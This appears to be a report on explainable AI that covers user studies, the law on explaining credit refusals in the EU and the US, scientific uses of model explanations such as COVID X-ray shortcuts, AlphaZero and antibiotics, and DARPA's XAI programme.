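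This method would be hard to use in practice. It depended on participants reporting their trust in the system as a number after each decision, and attempts to infer trust from their behaviour were not accurate enough. Participants also learned the right answer after every case, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Each condition had only 20 or 30 participants, so the benefits could prove smaller in larger trials.

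### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Much of the field does not run experiments like these. Of the 617 machine-learning papers Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 77% proposed new methods and only 11% included a user study. They note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which the survey left out. They suspect that machine-learning researchers avoid such studies because they are slow and expensive.

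Existing studies often involve people and systems unlike those in real workplaces. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. An experienced loan officer may be better at spotting bad advice than a novice playing the part, or worse if the officer is rushing through a heavy caseload.

The 34 people who answered Moshkovitz and colleagues' questionnaire described a recent project that used explanations. Twenty said that increasing trust was one of their goals, but only four had run a user study. They more often chose a method because it was easy to use (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Fifteen said they had difficulty explaining the results to the people meant to use them.

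Despite this, 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. But the answers need not conflict with the experiments. Many respondents were looking for patterns in data or debugging a model, and an engineer can test a wrong lead from an explanation before changing anything, while a loan officer usually has only the file, the score and a few minutes to decide.

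## Business and law: explaining decisions to the people they affect

By the time applicant A receives a refusal, the lender has probably explained its model to its own staff several times. Engineers use explanations to find errors, such as a column of bad data. Validators, who check models other people built, use them for *model-risk control*, which means limiting the harm to a bank from relying on a faulty model. In both cases, the people who produce and read the explanation want the same thing. When the lender sends A a notice, their interests differ, because A wants the refusal reversed and the lender would usually rather not reopen the decision.

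*Accountability* is a duty to give reasons for a decision to someone who can contest them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) uses an example to show that giving reasons is not enough. A lender tells a refused applicant that she has a short credit history and too much debt for her income. She understands the decision, but she can't check the data behind it, test whether a change would alter the result or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

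Contesting a decision also differs from recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that recourse aims at a future decision and assumes the past one was sound. With recourse, A clears the debt and applies again. Someone who contests a decision wants to change the past one, for example by showing that the debt belongs to someone else.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

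The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts companies' use of solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Where it allows such decisions, Article 22 gives people the right to have a human step in, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, also mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals don't have the legal force of articles. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody had authoritatively settled what these provisions required, and that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) would have to do so.

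The Court did so, at least in part, on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the refusal was hard to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had given her neither meaningful information about the logic behind the check nor an adequate explanation of why it couldn't. That ruling was final, but it didn't specify what information the company had to give her. When the customer tried to enforce it, the Administrative Court in Vienna referred the question to the CJEU.

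Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score and the phone operator had refused the contract, so each might have said that the other had the duty to explain. An earlier judgment made that argument harder to make. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) notes that in 2023 the Court ruled, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that "decision" has a broad meaning in credit scoring.

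According to the CJEU's press release on the 2025 judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A summary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing adds that complex formulas or a full description of every step would not be enough either. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is the kind of information a counterfactual explanation contains.

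Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. It left the court in Vienna to decide the dispute.

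The phrase "actually applied" limits the use of post-hoc explanations. The surrogate model that gave A a 60, enough for approval, describes a procedure the lender did not apply, so the lender could hardly use it to explain a refusal. SHAP values are more accurate, but applicant B could not tell from them how the lender used the debt. The scores B would get after clearing the debt, finding a steady job or doing both would be more informative. The judgment doesn't require a complete description, which for a large neural network might be far too long to read, so the company can choose what to describe, at least until somebody challenges its choice.

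### A right that may not apply until December 2027

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as of July 2026, people can ask the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those for critical infrastructure.

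Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. If the lender refused A automatically, A would rely on the GDPR. If a loan officer made the final decision after looking at the score, Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply, but Article 86 could, because it covers any decision taken "on the basis of the output" of the system.

It is unclear whether A can use it today. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that an amending regulation published in July 2026 kept 2 August 2026 as the date from which the AI Act generally applies. But the amendment postponed the rules in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not mention it.

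On a literal reading, A has therefore had the right since August 2026. A lender could reply that the right exists only for high-risk systems, and that Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed chapter. On this view, no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to them. A could answer that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to delay it. A court may have to decide. In the meantime, the GDPR is the firmer basis for a request, but it may not help people who were refused by a human relying on a score.

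### Specific reasons under US credit law

In the United States, applicants who are refused credit have a more definite right to an explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can request them. The lender must state the principal reasons, and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

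The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of picking the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may look for the facts on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below applicants who only just passed. With a black box, the lender could make a similar comparison using SHAP values. Compared with the average applicant, applicant B loses 15 points for income and 5 for debt. Compared with an applicant who has the lowest passing score, 80 points, B loses 40 for income and 20 for debt. Either way, the notice would list income first and debt second.

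Those are the right reasons, but B would not learn from the notice that clearing the debt alone changes nothing. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a fact counted against someone, so a notice to A could contain little more than the word "debt". That is less than the CJEU requires, but it may be enough to make A check whether the debt on file is correct.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, had issued two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons and could not use a model's opacity as an excuse. In Circular 2023-03, it said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one. On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection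 Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the later circular, and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* names the earlier one.

The duty still applies after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the Bureau did not question the content or conclusions of the documents. It withdrew them mainly because it no longer wanted to issue guidance, and said it might restore some. Lenders that use black-box models therefore have no current statement of how the Bureau would enforce the duty. A court could still reach the circulars' conclusions from the regulation, which makes no exception for complex models.

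A further rule, published in April 2026 and effective from 21 July, made other changes to Regulation B. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and ends *disparate-impact* claims under the Act. These claims allowed applicants to challenge a policy that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group, without proving that the lender intended the harm. The changes don't affect the reasons given in a refusal notice, but they limit what an applicant can do with those reasons, because a suspicious pattern in the lender's decisions is no longer enough for a claim under the Act. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow one.

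### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors also want banks to understand their models because a bank can lose money by relying on a bad one. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The new version covers how banks develop, test, monitor and govern models, including those they buy from other companies. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

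The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* confirms that it covers other AI models, so a neural network that scores loans falls within it. A chatbot that advises a loan officer would probably be excluded, although the bank is still responsible for deciding how to control it. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow. None of this gives A any rights. A bank could follow the guidance closely, satisfy itself that its model predicts defaults well, and still send A a notice that gives "debt" as the only reason.

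### When the explainer has something to lose

Under the EU and US rules, the company that made a decision is also the one that explains it. Bordt and colleagues call such a setting *adversarial*, because the company knows that the recipient may use the explanation against it. In a *cooperative* setting, such as debugging, both sides benefit from the most revealing explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful in cooperative settings but are unsuitable in adversarial ones, because the company has too many acceptable explanations to choose from.

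Suppose the lender suspects its debt records are full of errors and doesn't want A to ask about them. It can discourage the question without lying if it calculates A's Shapley values by comparing A with someone who has none of the three advantages, which gives debt a value of 0. The values are correct, but A would have no reason to check the debt entry. A comparison with someone who has all three advantages would have attributed the whole shortfall to debt.

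Bordt and colleagues describe four things a company can vary: the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself. On German credit data with 20 facts per person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals they generated for a set of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression. On medical data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could look quite different even for a person who got the same prediction from both. A company with several equally accurate models could therefore choose the one with the most convenient explanations.

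An outside examiner could check whether the explanations match the model, but only by querying the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates for different groups on data the examiner chooses. Their argument is convincing for a regulator with staff and data, but an applicant with 20 facts on file and only a few queries may not know which fact to change first. An explanation can suggest where to look, as long as the applicant can then check it.

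### Why an error nearby does not overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the company wants to hide anything. They ask whether an accurate explanation would oblige a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal. Many proposals assume that applicants can compare an explanation with common sense. For example, if the explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved A's chances, something seems to be wrong with the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even when common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error on some case close to the applicant's.

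In one of their counterexamples, given here with slightly different numbers, each applicant has a value between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve people whose chance is above 50%, but its model doubles every value below 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A counterfactual shows that someone at 0.26 would get an estimate of 52% and a loan. Two people this similar should get the same decision, and since neither is likely to repay, the model's mistake is approving the second. The refused applicant has found a fault in the model, but it gives the lender no reason to change the refusal.

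The paper proposes three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The simplest is proof that the data are wrong. If A shows that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the corrected score is 90, and a lender that trusts its model has to accept the new score. To make this case, A needs to be able to see the data on file and run the model on corrected facts.

Another kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, changing only choices such as the random starting weights, and 70 of them refuse A while 30 approve. Whichever decision A's facts justify, at least 30 of the models are wrong about A, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This is a good reason to look at the application again, but it doesn't show which decision is right. Agreement would also prove little,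 since 100 models trained on the same bad data can all be wrong.

The remaining kind is evidence that the model never considered, such as a letter showing that a relative has agreed to pay off A's debt. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the lender makes the best possible use of them. In practice, the lender has no model for such letters, so A has to argue that the letter matters and an employee has to judge it.

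Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to all this, because it lets them express their point of view and requires companies to correct inaccurate data. The CJEU's suggestion about variations in personal data covers the results of some what-if queries, but the court has not said that people may make their own. This could also be a lot of work for the lender, which would have to train many models, answer queries without revealing its methods, and read what applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions.

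### Counterfactuals that can support a challenge

Huang and Grote offer a partial defence of explanations. They imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would have been offered the job if he had either one more year of experience or been white. An employer that wanted to avoid trouble would mention only the experience, especially if that was the smallest change that would have led to an offer. But the counterfactual in which only his race changes would give Kenji strong grounds for a challenge, even if he knew nothing else about how the model works.

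This is consistent with the result about nearby errors. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside and consider only whether a decision follows from the facts. They also ask what would justify reversing a decision, whereas Huang and Grote ask what would justify reviewing one. A review takes less evidence, so an explanation can justify a review without justifying a reversal.

Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult. People mostly can't change the facts that must not count, such as race or age, so advice on recourse will leave them out. These facts can also matter in combination. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Three such yes-or-no facts give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. Some cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar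 disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. To contest this, he would have needed to show not only that a better test result would have got him an interview, but also that his illness had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times. Lenders have good reason to want a limit. This lender has only eight kinds of applicant, so eight queries would reveal its entire model, although copying a model that uses 20 yes-or-no facts this way would take over a million. Huang and Grote also argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. An applicant whose file includes a stranger's debt could find the mistake more easily by reading the file.

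### Evidence from court cases

Stewart also wants people to be able to query the system before they have to sue. Stewart draws on 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged decisions that involved an algorithm. The table shows the outcomes by how much evidence about the system the challengers had obtained.

| Evidence about the system | Won | Lost | Still open | Share won, of cases resolved |
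|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

We can infer little from this striking contrast about what access to evidence would do for the people who now lack it. Only 11 cases without evidence had ended, and people with strong cases may find evidence more easily. One researcher did all the coding, and the way borderline cases were coded favoured the result. A case counted as having partial evidence if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. Specific claims are more likely to win anyway. Stewart accepts that selection probably explains much of the pattern and does not claim that access causes success.

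All six challengers who lost despite full evidence were suing online platforms, which a US law known as Section 230 shields from many claims. Evidence doesn't help if the law doesn't recognise the complaint. Stewart lists other points at which a challenge can fail, and an explanation helps with none of them: there may be nowhere to appeal, no standard for judging the appeal, or no correction after a successful one.

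### Audits and recorded reasons

People can sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation of the model. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had found that the company's hiring software filtered out older applicants. The pattern was visible in the results across many applicants. According to the commission's complaint, one rejected applicant also found it herself when she submitted an otherwise identical application with a more recent birth date and was offered an interview. An auditor can run both kinds of test before anyone sues. However, an audit of 100,000 decisions may find that a model is accurate and treats groups alike, yet miss that A's file contains someone else's debt. Audits therefore can't replace A's right to see the data and contest the result.

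An audit of results also cannot show why a company built its model in a certain way. This has become more important under US credit law, because the April 2026 rule still forbids lenders from intentionally using a neutral-looking fact as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. SHAP values may show that postcodes lowered an applicant's score, but they cannot show why the lender used postcodes. Emails, minutes and design documents might contain evidence of the lender's purpose.

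McDermid and colleagues want developers to be able to explain such choices, beginning with the training data. Developers also decide how to balance different kinds of error. If the lender raised its threshold from 55 to 85, it would refuse applicants who now pass with 80 points, turning away some people who would repay in order to avoid some who wouldn't. An explanation of A's score can't justify that trade-off, or the choice of what the model predicts. Huang and Grote cite a health system that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed, although the two can differ. A faithful explanation of one patient's score could fail to reveal that difference.

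Companies can publish some of these choices in a *model card*, a short document that describes how a model performs and which value judgements went into it. A record is more credible if the company wrote it before using the model, since reasons written after a complaint may be excuses. This lender's record would have to explain why low debt earns 40 points only with a steady income. If the recorded reason is that low debt alone did not predict repayment among past borrowers, A can ask for the figures and have someone check them. If nobody recorded a reason, the lender can tell A how the model treats the debt but not why it should treat it that way.

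## Explanations in science: from the model to the world

Scientists usually explain a model because they want to understand the thing it predicts, such as a disease. But an accurate explanation of the model can be a poor explanation of the disease. Philosophers of science illustrate the problem with a flagpole, an example that *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) recounts. Anyone who knows the length of the pole's shadow, s, and the angle of the sun above the horizon, θ, can calculate the pole's height:

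height = s · tan θ

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. A neural network could learn from measurements to predict a pole's height from the length of its shadow without ever making a mistake. SHAP would correctly show that the shadow's length contributed to the prediction. But the pole's height causes the shadow's length, and nothing in the network or its SHAP values shows the direction of causation.

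### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the flagpole problem affects every scientific use of XAI. They describe a chain of two approximations:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

The model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and the explanation is faithful if it matches the model. A scientist might conclude from the explanation that a highly ranked input helps to cause a disease. Even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not establish this, because neither depends on the model capturing the causes and mechanisms behind the outcomes.

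For example, suppose a cell responds when an odd number of 20 chemical signals are present. The parity network described earlier, which counts its inputs with 20 hidden units, would predict the response every time. But the cell might contain a single molecular switch that each signal flips. A biologist who used a perfect description of the network to explain the cell would then be wrong. If the cell did count signals, the biologist would be right, but only by luck, because the network's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness would be the same in both cases. A more detailed description of the network wouldn't help. Oh and Jin extend their argument to the circuits that mechanistic interpretability finds.

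The argument is more convincing for mechanisms than for the effects of changing an input. If researchers switched each signal on and off in the laboratory, and the network predicted every result, a faithful account of how its output depends on the signals would also correctly describe how the cell responds to them. Only the route from signal to response would remain unknown. However, many models learn from observational data, as the flagpole network did, and accuracy on such data doesn't show what an intervention would do.

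Scientists can also build known causes into a model's design, so that a faithful explanation of the model describes real causes. Oh and Jin reply that the scientists had to know those causes beforehand, so they did not discover them through the explanation.

Someone buying rope for the flag can still trust the flagpole network's answer of 10 metres without knowing how the network produced it. Reliabilists, among whom Oh and Jin cite Durán, hold that a good record of prediction is enough to justify belief in some claims. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions and reject it only for claims about mechanisms. In practice, the two kinds of claim are easy to confuse, because a ranking of inputs that comes with an accurate prediction looks like a list of causes.

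### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

A *how-possibly* explanation describes causes that could produce a phenomenon, and a *how-actually* explanation identifies the causes that did. Sullivan illustrates the difference in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. The model places two kinds of coin on a board. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board becomes segregated, even though being in the minority is not enough to make a coin move.

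Schelling's board shows that mild preferences could segregate a city without any institutional racism, but not that they did so in any real city. Researchers tested this years later and found some limited evidence that preferences contribute. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target *link uncertainty*. Studying why people move house would reduce this uncertainty, but examining the coins more closely would not.

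Sullivan argues that the same is true of neural networks, and compares three that are equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. This suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and the patterns it finds are hypotheses for clinical studies to examine.

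The remaining network classified people as gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures, which prenatal hormones do not explain, and Sullivan cites other evidence against the theory. Scientists therefore learned almost nothing from the network about the origins of sexual orientation, even though it was accurate.

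Sullivan concludes that weak links limit scientific understanding more than opacity does. The comparison supports this, but explanations of the model are still needed. Researchers can only look for evidence of a link if they know which link to test, and the objection about grooming depends on knowing something about what the network uses.

Oh and Jin agree that explanations of a model can suggest how-possibly explanations of the world, but only if scientists have prior theory or a way to run a test. Otherwise they can't tell a promising feature from an accident of the training data. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of model a neural network is. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares networks to highly idealised toy models such as Schelling's. The comparison extends Fleisher's defence of idealisation in LIME to science. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about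 Link Uncertainty*, instead treats networks as phenomenological models, which capture regularities without describing what produces them. Schelling's model at least describes a possible mechanism, which a network that predicts schizophrenia from medical records may not do.

### Chest X-rays that gave away their source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks had learned. The 408 images of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, while the 112,120 images of patients without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from.

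The networks performed well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better. Counting only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not help either, so differences in how the two collections defined a positive case did not explain the drop.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the outline of the heart and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, which changed the networks' output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks were therefore using the letters, as the heatmaps had indicated.

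A heatmap marks a letter on an X-ray in the same way as a cloudy patch in the lung. DeGrave and colleagues needed to know what radiologists look for and how the images had been collected to recognise that only the patch is a sign of disease. The drop in performance at the Spanish hospitals was independent evidence that the networks relied on something specific to the original sources.

Testing at new hospitals may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. The networks also used the patient's position in the image, which differed between positive and negative images in both collections. Some of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore have come from position. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

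Oh and Jin use this case to show why more data may not help. Imagine that one network bases its predictions on the lungs and another on the patient's position. If the two signs agree in every available image, the networks make the same predictions and pass the same tests. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but researchers may have to create it by editing an existing image, or find a ward that positions everybody the same way. To do either, they must already suspect that position matters. Explanations of the networks trained on X-rays with a planted hospital tag had a similar weakness: they were better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at revealing an unknown one.

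Heatmaps that look medically sensible are weak evidence that a model is free of bias. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a network by Bassi and Attux whose heatmaps matched areas that radiologists consider potentially important. Bias in the dataset still affected the network's results.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they explain any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the shortcut is present. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was part of the Spanish project whose COVID-19 images DeGrave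 and colleagues had combined with negative images from another collection. Networks trained on that combination did badly on data from elsewhere. A collection can therefore pass a test for two kinds of shortcut and still cause problems when combined with another.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Much of what it learned is familiar. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could read many human chess concepts from its internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have:

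1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with some that it rejected. They searched for a pattern v in the network's internal activity z that was at least as strong in the chosen continuation at every step t, so that v·z_t(chosen) ≥ v·z_t(rejected). Each pattern was a candidate concept.
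3. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on some example positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts, without a description of them. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the results are anonymous.

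| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, weakened the defences around the opponent's king by drawing the pawn forward. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

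Players can check this without trusting any explanation of AlphaZero, because the rules of chess are completely known and they can play out both versions. The evidence that AlphaZero's ideas are good therefore comes from playing out the moves. The experiment with the grandmasters tested whether people could learn the ideas, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is weaker. Studying any of AlphaZero's games might have prepared them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues checked for this in the computer student by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, and it improved much less. They did not run the same comparison with the grandmasters, though they argue that players this strong look for unusual moves anyway. They also concede that it may not be clear what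 the puzzles for one concept have in common. The players may have learned something useful from AlphaZero other than the pattern v.

### Antibiotics and diabetes

Biologists have no complete set of rules, so they have to do experiments. The best-known success is *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, by Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023). They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic they were to human cells. Then they trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to make predictions for about 12 million other compounds.

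For compounds that the networks predicted to be effective and safe, the team searched for a smaller part of the molecule that was enough to keep the predicted antibiotic activity high. This part is a kind of sufficient reason for the prediction. Compounds that shared such a part formed a possible new class of antibiotics. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in these classes. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* and reduced infections in mice.

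The tests on bacteria and mice showed that the compounds work. The explanations helped the team decide which compounds to test. They would have been useful for that even if some had been wrong, since a wrong suggestion would only have led to a failed test. The explanations did not show how the compounds kill bacteria. The team investigated that in further experiments, which suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane.

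Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) studied a disease whose causes are harder to test. In *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections identifies traits of type 2 diabetes*, they used XAI to find features of pancreatic tissue that are associated with the disease. If the same features appeared in tissue from other hospitals, prepared by other laboratories, they would be less likely to result from how the samples were collected. But a tissue section records a single moment, so by itself it can't show whether a feature helps cause diabetes or results from the disease or its treatment. Researchers could learn more by following people from before they fall ill, or by altering the feature in animals and seeing whether diabetes develops.

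How much of this evidence is enough depends on how people use the finding. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that a model needs stronger outside validation when a mistake would do more harm. A tissue feature that XAI has picked out may justify an experiment on mice, but a doctor would need results from such experiments, and then from trials in people, before treating a patient based on it.

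## Explanations in military systems

Scientists can usually test what an explanation suggests before anyone relies on it, but a soldier may have only seconds to accept or reject a recommended target, and may never learn whether the decision was right. The US military began funding research on explanations for such users in 2017, through a programme that helped bring XAI into the mainstream.

### DARPA's research programme

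In August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, published a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The call set two problems. The first involved an intelligence analyst whose software searches videos, pictures and text. The second involved an operator who reviews the past missions of an autonomous system, such as a simulated drone, before giving it new tasks.

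DARPA suggested three approaches. *Deep explanation* meant changing neural networks so that they learn features people can name, or training a second network to write explanations. *Interpretable models* included rule lists, and *model induction* covered surrogate methods such as LIME, which was new that year. DARPA wanted a range of methods because it believed the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain. The graph that Gunning and Aha later used to illustrate this trade-off was notional, and comparisons on tabular data have since given mixed results.

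Eleven technical teams started work in May 2017. Three worked on both problems, three on only the autonomous system and five on only the analyst's recommendations. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons with concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could show which parts led it to answer "bicycle". A team at the Palo Alto Research Center worked on a map that divided a drone's flight path into segments and explained each one.

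A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA wanted it to summarise existing theories and then build a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work. The team completed the summary but could not build the computational model. It produced only a descriptive model of how explanations affect performance and trust, which the technical teams used to plan their experiments.

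### The evaluation and its limits

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. Gunning and Aha describe a design in which some people use a system without explanations, some with partial explanations and some with full ones. A control group uses the best available system that offers no explanations. Comparing people who had no explanations with those who had full ones shows how much the explanations help, while the control group shows whether making a system explainable has reduced its accuracy.

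DARPA had planned to give all the teams common problems in the second half of the programme, but dropped this so that the teams could explore a wider range of tasks. Instead, the laboratory scored the design of each team's user study. The scoring probably made the studies sounder, but without common problems it was hard to say which method worked best.

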